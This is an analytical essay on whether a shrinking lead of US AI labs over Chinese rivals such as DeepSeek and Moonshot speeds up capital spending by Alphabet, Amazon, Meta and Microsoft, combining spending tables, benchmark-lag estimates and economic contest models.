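# Does a Narrowing Gap Between Chinese and US AI Developers Speed Up AI Capital Spending?

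## The claim, the companies and the money

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train AI models and run them for users. Four American companies spend far more on it than anyone else: Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Their spending has risen steeply since 2023. Over the same years, Chinese developers have moved to within four to seven months of the best American models, according to a study by the UK's AI Security Institute described in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. One view is that the closer Chinese developers get, the more the American companies spend.

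The argument centers on two Chinese releases. The start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and according to The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026), it matched top American systems at a fraction of the cost. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* treats that release as the event that revealed a far narrower gap between China and the US.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, followed in July 2026 with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the strongest American models. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* gives Kimi K3's average cost as $0.94 per task, only slightly below the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

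The claim is that a smaller American lead raises the incentive to spend on compute, so American budgets grow faster than they otherwise would. A lab (a company that develops frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time) can wait for cheaper chips if it has a two-year lead. With only a four-month lead, it may lose its customers while it waits, and if leading in AI is worth a great deal, paying for more compute now looks less risky. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* quotes Lee Sustar, an analyst at Forrester Research, making a version of this argument in April 2026. He said the four companies kept making their bets because the payoff of AI leadership seemed so high, but he was commenting on their quarterly results, not on a Chinese release.

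The words "than they otherwise would" make the claim hard to test, because spending was already rising fast. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, by the research group Epoch AI, adds Oracle to the four companies and reports growth of about 70% a year since early 2023, nearly two years before R1. Under the plans the four had published by October 2026, their spending that year would be 73–78% above 2025, which is on the old trend or slightly above it. We would therefore expect spending to rise after a Chinese release whether or not the release had any effect. The trend can't refute the claim either, because growth might have slowed if fear of Chinese rivals hadn't kept it at 70%.

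Some observers draw the opposite conclusion from the same releases. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* thought K3 called the American companies' "frenetic" spending into question. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus contrasted $1 trillion of American spending with what China had spent. Many people had the same fear after R1, but The Korea Times points out that the industry then committed even more to hardware. This is evidence against the prediction that R1 would shrink budgets, but it does not show that R1 enlarged them.

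A real effect could take several forms. American companies might spend more in total. They might only spend sooner, opening a data centre in 2027 that was otherwise planned for 2029, so that yearly spending jumps and later sags. Or American spending might rise while world spending stays the same, because every chip that Microsoft secures is one that another buyer goes without. Economists who model technology races make a similar distinction. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more rivals shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

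### Who spends

The competing AI labs mostly do not own the computers they use. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which build very large data centres and sell computing by the hour or by long contract. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the biggest of these, and Oracle is smaller. Google also develops frontier models, as does Meta, which builds data centres mainly for its own use.

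Under this arrangement, most of the capital spending driven by the race between labs appears in the cloud companies' accounts, not the labs' own. When a lab concludes that it needs a larger model to stay ahead, it signs a contract with a cloud company. The cloud company adds the contract to its backlog (signed orders not yet delivered or counted as revenue), buys land, chips and power equipment, and records those purchases as capital spending. The lab starts paying when the machines run, and records the payments as a running cost.

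Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it has filed for a stock-market listing. Its updated prospectus disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays Fortune's reporting. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. Not all of the $895.4 billion is fixed debt. Press totals for Anthropic's deals were $518 billion in September and up to $807 billion in October, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the October estimate combines firm obligations with spending that may never happen.

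The September figure comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw and is the easiest to break down. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chip designer Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and more than $20 billion of capacity from the chip maker AMD. Anthropic must pay about 80% of the total whether or not it uses the capacity. If it buys less from Google than it promised, it owes Google the difference. The xAI deal is the main exception, since Anthropic can leave most of it on 90 days' notice.

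Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for about $253 billion of that draft, or just under half. The rest appears on other companies' books. In a $63 billion deal in October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes how Anthropic is extending this approach through a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which partners provide the land, power and operations and Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. The capital spending of the big cloud companies, the usual yardstick for the AI boom, therefore captures only part of the spending Anthropic has prompted, and probably a shrinking part.

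The suppliers also have mixed motives. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, sell it compute and compete with it. Microsoft, long OpenAI's main partner, now has Anthropic as a customer too. *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (Observer, 2026) argues that this strengthens Microsoft's position whichever model maker pulls ahead. A cloud company that sells to rival labs has less reason than a lab to care who leads, as long as its customers can pay.

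How labs use their compute also matters for the claim. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Fear of losing a lead would most directly affect that larger portion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI take over Anthropic's research, with an admission that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly told investors in July 2026 that "a substantial amount of the compute" went to training models "to be a leading lab", according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

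### What the four companies have spent

Capital spending (often "capex") is money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, servers and data centres. Guidance is a company's published forecast of that spending, which it usually revises each quarter. Leasing is the main complication. Under a finance lease, a company pays for equipment over most of its useful life, which is close to buying on credit. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, and companies leave it out of capital spending.

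The table uses the definition of capital spending in *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly tally on Charles Fitzgerald's blog, Platformonomics. It includes purchases of property and equipment, plus finance leases for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and excludes operating leases. The 2025 figures are Fitzgerald's own. Figures for earlier years are calculated from his growth rates, and some cells are empty because those rates don't go back far enough. The last column shows guidance as of October 2026, from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

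| Billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | – | 32 | 53 | 92 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | – | – | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Meta | – | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 29 | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Total | – | – | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

Voronoi helps fill in the missing years, using a slightly different measure that includes Oracle. Its five companies' combined capital spending rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $448 billion in 2025. Alphabet's spending rose by $62 billion and Amazon's by $71 billion, which implies that in 2022 Alphabet spent about $30 billion and Amazon about $60 billion.

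Amazon's figures in the table include spending on its shops, warehouses and satellite network, and about $38 billion of its 2025 figure was for businesses other than cloud. The companies also define their guidance differently. Amazon forecasts only cash spending, Microsoft includes finance leases, and Meta adds its repayments on such leases instead of the value of newly leased equipment. The mismatch is small compared with $740 billion.

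Differences of this kind explain most of the disagreement among published totals. For the third quarter of 2026, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, gives $207 billion, while Fitzgerald gives just over $210 billion. The whole gap comes from Amazon, which Fitzgerald puts at $78.7 billion instead of $75.8 billion because it includes Amazon's finance leases. Other published totals, about $246 billion for 2024 and $410 billion for 2025, are within about 2% of those in the table.

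Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of $359 billion for 2025, which is harder to reconcile with the table. Leaving out Microsoft's $29 billion of finance leases would close half the gap, and Microsoft's accounting year, which ends in June, may explain some of the rest. The same two factors probably explain why Chan, in testimony to a congressional committee, put Microsoft's AI spending in 2025 at $80 billion, compared with $118 billion in the table.

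Accounting can also change the totals when companies build just as much as before. In July 2026 Microsoft's expected capital spending for the year fell from $190 billion to $175 billion after it lengthened the assumed life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* noted beside the lower number that it was "still" $190 billion. *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta Q2 earnings* (UncoverAlpha, 2026) explains that, with the longer life, more of Microsoft's future data-centre leases will count as operating leases and drop out of capital spending. Meta keeps its very large Louisiana site in a separate entity, of which it owns 20%, and will book its payments for using the site as running costs. A $15 billion shift in one company's guidance may therefore reflect a bookkeeping choice, which makes it harder to test whether Chinese competition changes budgets.

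### When the money is committed

Companies decide to build a data centre long before they decide to equip it. Amazon's management told investors in July 2026, in remarks that UncoverAlpha reproduces, that spending on the building begins about two years before any server can go in. Management said Amazon usually buys the servers and networking equipment only a few months before switching them on, and doesn't buy them if the demand isn't there. The equipment is the larger expense. In the third quarter of 2026, Google put about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking, and the rest into data centres.

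Meta announced a planned site in El Paso, Texas, on 28 July 2026, twelve days after Kimi K3's release. The site is a joint venture with the investment firm BlackRock and has a planned capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the electricity use of 750,000 American homes. It is unlikely to have been a response to K3, because Meta had to settle the location, power and financing before the announcement, and companies do not arrange all that in twelve days. News of a rival model could have changed the project most easily during that earlier stage, when Meta could still have chosen a larger site, a smaller one or none.

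Construction comes next. Fitzgerald dates Meta's lease payments in Texas from 2028 and puts the expected cost of the Texas and Louisiana projects at $41 billion together. With Louisiana at $27 billion, that leaves about $14 billion for Texas. While the builders are at work, news from China could lead Meta to hurry or to stretch the schedule, but walking away would be expensive. (In Louisiana, Meta has guaranteed its partners' returns in case it does not renew the lease.)

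Meta has to order the servers some months before the halls are ready. At Google's 65-to-35 ratio of equipment to buildings, a $14 billion building calls for about $26 billion of equipment. That may be too high, since S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) puts the capital cost of a complete gigawatt at $25–30 billion, based on a 2025 estimate. Either way, Meta has not yet committed this very large sum, and its finance chief, Susan Li, has described the long-term plan as putting up buildings now and deciding on servers later. A rival's release could raise or lower the order, since Meta might respond to a strong Chinese model by filling the halls faster, or conclude from a cheap one that it needs fewer machines.

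Once the servers are running, the money has been spent, and a rival's release can change only how the servers are used. Amazon expects a data centre to bring in significant revenue as soon as it opens, and expects to recover the cost of the servers in a little under three years. Meta would earn its return from advertising and AI services, or by renting out the capacity.

Investors worry about overbuilding, so executives have a reason to stress how late they can change their plans. Other figures suggest they have less freedom to do so. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, including for equipment and energy. Labs also commit early. Anthropic links its recent gains in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12–18 months ahead. Amazon said in July that customers had already reserved most of its 2027 capacity.

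The response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, suggests how long the delay might be. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its capital spending by 45% in 2023. Amazon's cloud division and Meta cut theirs that year, and Google, despite an internal "Code Red", took more than a year to build noticeably faster. If companies respond to Chinese models at Google's pace, construction prompted by DeepSeek R1 would begin to appear in their accounts during 2026, and that prompted by Kimi K3 not before the second half of 2027.

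## How large the gap is and how it has moved

If a shrinking US lead makes American companies spend more, their spending plans should jump when the lead shrinks. Testing this requires knowing when it shrank. Estimates of the lead in late 2026 range from three to nine months, partly because researchers measure it in two ways. Some count the months between a US model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Others subtract the best Chinese score from the best US score on the same day.

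### Months behind and points behind

Epoch AI does both with its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single overall score. To find how many months China trails on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score that day and finds the last day when the leading US model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

At the beginning of December 2025, the best Chinese model in the index was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.28 points. The US frontier had passed that score on 16 April with OpenAI's o3 (146.76), so China was about seven and a half months behind. The best US model in December was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.99 points, 8.7 points ahead of Qwen3-Max. According to another Epoch AI estimate, the US frontier had been gaining about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8.7 points takes about seven and a half months, which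 matches the lag measured by date.

The point gap and the time gap move very differently from day to day, though. On 17 November 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro led with 150.34, and the point gap was about 5. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, which widened the point gap to 8.7 but added only one day to the time gap. A Chinese model that scored two points higher than Qwen3-Max would have passed o3 and cut the time gap by weeks or months overnight.

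The gap in months and the gap in points also move differently when the frontier advances faster. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026 the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points. The gap in points had changed little since December, but the gap in months had nearly halved. The most likely reason is that US labs were improving faster, so they gained the same number of points in less time. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi similarly wrote that Moonshot's July model was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now".

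### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it on Epoch AI's index until May 2024. That 14-month gap was the widest; the average across 2023–2025 was seven months and the minimum four. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a steeper fall, from 17.5–31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in the 2026 edition of Stanford's yearly report. The first figure is a range in percentage points and the second a single percentage, so they probably come from different tests and overstate the change.

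Chinese labs caught up with GPT-4's successors during 2024. DeepSeek's V3, released that December, scored 94.1 on a composite of four tests by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses a different index and puts V3 9.8 months behind. R1 followed in January 2025, and Epoch AI's scores put it about 3 points behind OpenAI's o1. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models across 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), also finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

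The release of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 widened the US lead to about 7 points on Epoch AI's index. In July, Alibaba's Qwen3 came within about 2 points of xAI's Grok 4, but by December GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had widened the lead again, to 8.7 points.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own evaluations, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. In June, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

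Kimi K3 was released on 16 July. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scores models on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of difficult tests. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Kimi K3 third with 57 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. A month earlier, the firm had scored the best open-weight models at 44, 16 points behind Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The scale had not changed in between (Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 56 both times), so this is the clearest case of rapid narrowing on record.

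Even so, thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six, and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. On that reading, K3 was on schedule and drew attention because it was a large model from a lab few observers followed.

By September K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from the American labs Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. A lab with several models takes several places, so a fall in rank looks worse than it is. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

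### Why estimates for late 2026 differ

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, measured from when the best proprietary models had the same overall score. If the frontier rose from 47 points in early September to 65 in late November, a gap of 18 points, though very wide, would amount to less than three months.

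Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap covers only cybersecurity and compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate might be shorter if it used Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is probably better than GLM-5.3 at cyberattacks. On ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on software, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 91, according to a table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

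The nine-month gap is a projection. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* starts from a September estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, and assumes that tighter chip rules and defences against copying will widen the gap. Mozilla's best-fit estimate was 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla based it on the length of task, measured in human working time, that each model can complete with a 50% success rate.

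SPAR (2026), a research programme, found that the measured gap between the two countries varied nearly fivefold from one metric to another. For example, in the table from IT之家, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 58.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. But it loses by 38.1 to 68.1 on a version of that test with scientific tasks, and by 39.4 to 65.8 on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions. Under the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, these three results alone would leave it about 6 points behind.

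Ordinary users see much less of a difference. On Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, the best American model had 1,527 points in late November and the best Chinese one 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. The gap in points was about 2.6%, almost the same as in Stanford's spring report, which appears to rest on the same kind of votes.

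Public tests understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on a coding test that CAISI wrote itself, so that no answers could have leaked into the training data, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

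The range of four to seven months comes from a British study, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also covers only cybersecurity. The lag in that field had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder notes that the gap was wider on long simulated attacks than on narrow tasks.

A single index can also show a trend that its parts do not. In *Prediction*, Dborin extrapolated the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis' index and projected parity on 3 December 2026. Across 18 separate benchmarks, however, he found that the average lag was flat at just under five months. On the projected date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

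Some of the gap's growth from 3 points in July to 18 in November comes from new tests in the Artificial Analysis index. An earlier revision of the index had doubled the gap between two unchanged models from 6 points to 12. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 60 points and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 54, and in June, after the revision, they had 55 and 43. Artificial Analysis revised the index several more times by November, adding harder tasks and raising the weight of private ones from 40% to 45%, according to a post that The Code archived. Kimi K3's fall in rank and Arena's ratings, which put July's models and November's on one scale, suggest that the rest of the growth is real. In the late-November list from IT之家, Claude Fable 5 is 16 points ahead of K3, still the best Chinese model there, and the new leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, is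 39 ahead.

**Open-weight models and Chinese models.** Many studies use open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese ones, which works better now than it used to. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI gives an average lag of three months for open-weight models, less than half its figure for Chinese models over nearly the same period. The substitution understated the Chinese lag in the early years because American companies, notably Meta with its Llama series, made many of the best open-weight models. It now overstates the lag because Alibaba has not released the weights of its newest model, Qwen4-Max. On Arena's website coding leaderboard, Qwen4-Max trails the leader by 70 points, while the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by 139.

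**Unreleased models.** All of these figures compare models that the public can use, or nearly so. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The Chinese lag in December 2025 was seven and a half months counted from the release, but would be more than eleven counted from the announcement. Anthropic was already building Claude Opus 5 when K3 appeared, and by August Opus 5 scored 63 to K3's 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Chinese labs have unfinished models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. This matters for the claim because executives who set compute budgets know what their own labs have in reserve, while investors mostly see the public scores.

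### What narrows the gap and what widens it

Chinese labs train capable models with far less compute than US labs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. It estimates that xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, took about 80 times as many, yet Grok 3 scored 6 points lower. Some of the savings come from attention, the part of a model that relates each piece of a text to all the others. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the chip analyst Brendan Burke, who credits Chinese labs with methods that cut this calculation about tenfold. Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold efficiency gain from K2 to K3, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Some of K3's progress also comes from its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters,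 more than any earlier open-weight model, and thezvi doubts that Moonshot can soon repeat such a jump.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain part of those savings. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using bulk subscriptions to American models to extract "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributed. thezvi, who is skeptical of the Chinese labs' claims, considers it clearly part of K3's success but "nothing close to the whole story". Because a lab can distill only a model it can already query, distillation can shorten the lag but would not by itself put a Chinese lab in front.

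Chinese labs have also rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and smuggling networks have brought restricted Nvidia chips into China, Axios reports. The best evidence that this access mattered comes from the period after Washington tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026. Reuters reported that Z.ai postponed releases for lack of advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported unused computing capacity in the region, according to Tom's Hardware.

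The Chinese lag fell from 14 months to about four despite chip controls, which should widen the gap because the domestic substitutes are much weaker. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models, and has half the memory. Burke thinks the chip shortage pushed Chinese labs towards efficient methods. The controls probably slowed China less than Washington hoped, at least until it closed the rental route.

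American labs have made distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and several labs now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful material for copying a model. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information reported that DeepSeek was struggling with this. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their many users.

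The US advantage in compute widens the gap more than any other factor. A White House report that Osmonbekov cites puts the American share of the world's compute at 74%. Heavy American spending should lengthen the lead, though Chinese rivals can gain some of the resulting capability through distillation. This makes it harder to test whether a narrowing gap speeds up spending, because if the two move together, the spending may be causing the change in the gap.

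### Phases of narrowing and widening

Most of these phases are shorter than the two years it takes to build a data centre, so a fair test looks at capital spending guidance. If a narrowing gap speeds up spending, guidance should rise faster than its trend after the narrowing phases and more slowly after the widening ones. Points in the table are on Epoch AI's index unless otherwise noted.

| Period | Direction | Evidence |
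|---|---|---|
| March 2023 – May 2024 | Widening | Lag behind GPT-4 grows to 14 months |
| May 2024 – January 2025 | Narrowing | R1 comes within about 3 points of o1; yaroslavvb, using another index, still has a lag near 10 months in December |
| February – April 2025 | Widening | o3 opens a gap of about 7 points |
| May – July 2025 | Narrowing | Qwen3 comes within about 2 points of Grok 4 |
| August – December 2025 | Widening | 8.7 points and seven and a half months |
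| January – July 2026 | Narrowing | CAISI's estimates fall from eight months to six; on Artificial Analysis' index the gap drops from 16 points to 3 between mid-June and mid-July |
| August – early December 2026 | Widening in points, unclear in months | K3 falls from third to ninth; 18 points on Artificial Analysis' revised index, but only 93 days by Raschka's count |

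## Why a close rival can make the leader spend more

Economists call it a contest when rivals spend money to raise their chance of winning a prize and don't get that money back, whether they win or lose. The AI race fits this description fairly well. The prize is the profit from leading in AI, and a lab can't recover what it spent on training if a rival releases a better model first. In the simplest contest, a leader spends more as its rival gets closer. But this effect is weak when the two are nearly even, and it reverses once the leader has more than one strong rival.

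### Two rivals and one prize

Suppose an American leader spends x₁ on compute, a Chinese rival spends x₂, and the winner takes a prize worth V. In the standard model, a contestant's chance of winning is its share of total spending. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies this model to elections, lawsuits and patents. The gap between the two firms is represented by a number a, between 0 and 1, that measures how effective the rival's spending is. The leader then wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + a·x₂). If a = 0.5, a dollar of the rival's money counts for half a dollar of the leader's, so the leader wins two times in three when both spend the same.

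Each firm keeps spending until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. This means V·a·x₂/(x₁ + a·x₂)² = 1 for the leader and V·a·x₁/(x₁ + a·x₂)² = 1 for the rival. Both conditions can hold only if x₁ = x₂, so each firm spends x = V·a/(1+a)².

| Effectiveness of the rival's spending (a) | Each firm spends | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
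| 0.25 | 0.16V | 80% | 0.64V |
| 0.5 | 0.22V | 67% | 0.44V |
| 0.75 | 0.24V | 57% | 0.33V |
| 1 | 0.25V | 50% | 0.25V |

A leader facing a weak rival will probably win anyway, so spending an extra dollar does little to improve its chances. As the rival improves, the outcome becomes less certain and the extra dollar is more likely to decide it. The leader's spending rises by 39% when the rival's relative strength, a, goes from 0.25 to 0.5, but by only 12.5% when a goes from 0.5 to 1. If Chinese labs were already fairly close before DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K3, this model predicts only a small response to either release. The model also holds the prize, V, fixed, although a close rival may shrink it. An 11% smaller prize would cancel the whole rise in spending from a = 0.5 to a = 1.

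The prediction that both sides spend the same amount is plainly wrong for the US and China. One way to fix this is to assume that the Chinese lab has less to win, perhaps because many Western companies won't buy from it. If it can win only half of V, the leader still spends 0.22V, as in the table, but the rival spends 0.11V.

Another repair is to cap what the rival can spend, which probably fits Chinese labs better. They need little compute to train capable models, so they seem to be held back more by a shortage of chips than by poor use of them. Let z = a·x₂ be the rival's spending multiplied by its effectiveness. The leader's best reply is to spend √(V·z) − z. If z is 1% of V, the leader spends 9% of V. If better training methods double z to 2% of V, the leader spends 12%, about a third more. The claim that a narrowing gap speeds up American spending is therefore strongest when the rival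 has few chips but learns to use them better.

In the same formula, the leader's spending rises with z only until z reaches a quarter of V. If z rises further, the leader spends less, because its rivals already spend so much that another dollar barely changes its chances.

All of this depends on how spending affects the chance of winning. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) compared the contest models that economists commonly use and called the one in the table a "knife-edge case". Apart from close variants, they knew of no other widely used model in which both firms spend most when they are exactly equal. In one of their alternatives, extra effort adds the same amount to a firm's chance of winning however far ahead it is, and the leader's advantage makes its own effort more productive. A leader with a 10% advantage then makes 10% more effort and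 spends 21% more than it would if the firms were equal, so it cuts its spending if its rival catches up.

The usual argument is that when one side is much weaker, it gives up and the stronger side then relaxes. However, *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) found that favourites in the darts tournaments it studied played slightly better against weaker opponents.

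### Several American rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another as well as with Moonshot. When n equal firms compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n−1)/n².

| Number of equal firms | Each firm spends | All firms together spend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250V | 0.500V |
| 3 | 0.222V | 0.667V |
| 4 | 0.188V | 0.750V |
| 5 | 0.160V | 0.800V |

Suppose three American firms are level and a Chinese firm joins them as an equal. Each American firm cuts its spending from 0.222V to 0.188V, so total American spending falls by about 16%, from 0.667V to 0.563V. World spending rises to 0.75V because the new firm spends more than the other three cut. The American firms cut back because each already faced 0.444V of spending by the other two, which is above the quarter-of-V limit.

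The case of a weaker Chinese firm does not support the claim either. When three equally matched American firms spend 0.667V between them, the Chinese firm's first dollar returns an expected 1.5·a dollars. It therefore enters only if a is above two-thirds, and until then its progress does not change any firm's budget. As a rises from two-thirds to 1, American spending falls gradually to the amount in the table. With two equally matched American firms, the Chinese firm enters once a passes one-half, and American spending again falls.

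The claim holds up better if one American firm is clearly ahead of everybody. If a leader has one American and one Chinese rival, both equally far behind, it spends more as the two of them improve, but only until each is two-thirds as effective as the leader. Which case applies depends on how close the American labs are to one another. When K3 came out, Anthropic led OpenAI by one point on Artificial Analysis' index. Benchmark points don't translate into values of a, but a one-point lead looks much more like several level firms than like one firm far ahead. On this model, K3 should have lowered American spending slightly or left it unchanged.

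Two complications don't matter much. First, spending may enlarge the prize, for example because better models find more uses. In Corchón's version, if every dollar that anyone spends adds 50 cents to the prize, each firm spends twice as much, but the entry of a fourth firm still cuts each firm's budget by the same 16%. Second, the price of compute doesn't affect spending, because if chips cost half as much, each firm would buy twice as many.

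The formula also gives a rough idea of how large a prize, V, would justify today's budgets. If the four big American companies were equal contestants, and all of the $720–740 billion they plan to spend in 2026 were contest spending, V would have to be about $970 billion to justify that year's spending alone. The true figure is lower, since part of the money pays for capacity that customers have already ordered.

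### Races that last for years

In the contests above, firms choose their spending once. Real labs see each other's AI models and respond. Economists have studied this kind of response since the 1980s in models of patent races, where the first firm to finish gets the patent. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) reviews these models. In the models of Grossman and Shapiro (1985) and Harris and Vickers (1987), the leader spends more than the follower, and both spend more as the gap shrinks.

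Suppose, for example, that V goes to the first firm to win two rounds, which could be two generations of models, and that the firms' spending is equally effective. If each has won one round, the last round is the simple contest between equals, in which each spends 0.25V and expects a profit of 0.25V.

One round earlier, one firm leads 1–0. If the leader wins, it gets V. If it loses, it returns to a tie worth 0.25V, so it has 0.75V at stake. The follower has only 0.25V at stake, because winning the round earns it only the tie. The leader spends 0.14V and the follower 0.05V, and the leader wins three times in four. But if the follower wins, the leader's spending rises from 0.14V to 0.25V in the next round, a 78% increase. In the simple contest, going from a = 0.5 to a = 1 raised spending by only 12.5%.

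This model is the best theoretical support for the claim, but it has only two firms, and the big jump in spending comes in the final round. A firm that expects many more rounds, as AI labs presumably do, has less at stake in each one. Spending in the model also falls back as soon as the leader pulls ahead again, and American labs have usually done that in less time than it takes to build a data centre.

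A follower affects the leader's spending only if it can overtake. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that under some conditions a firm with a tiny head start can drive its rivals out. A follower that can never get in front expects to lose and drops out, and the leader then has no reason to hurry. If the follower can "leapfrog", meaning become the firm expected to finish first, the race continues.

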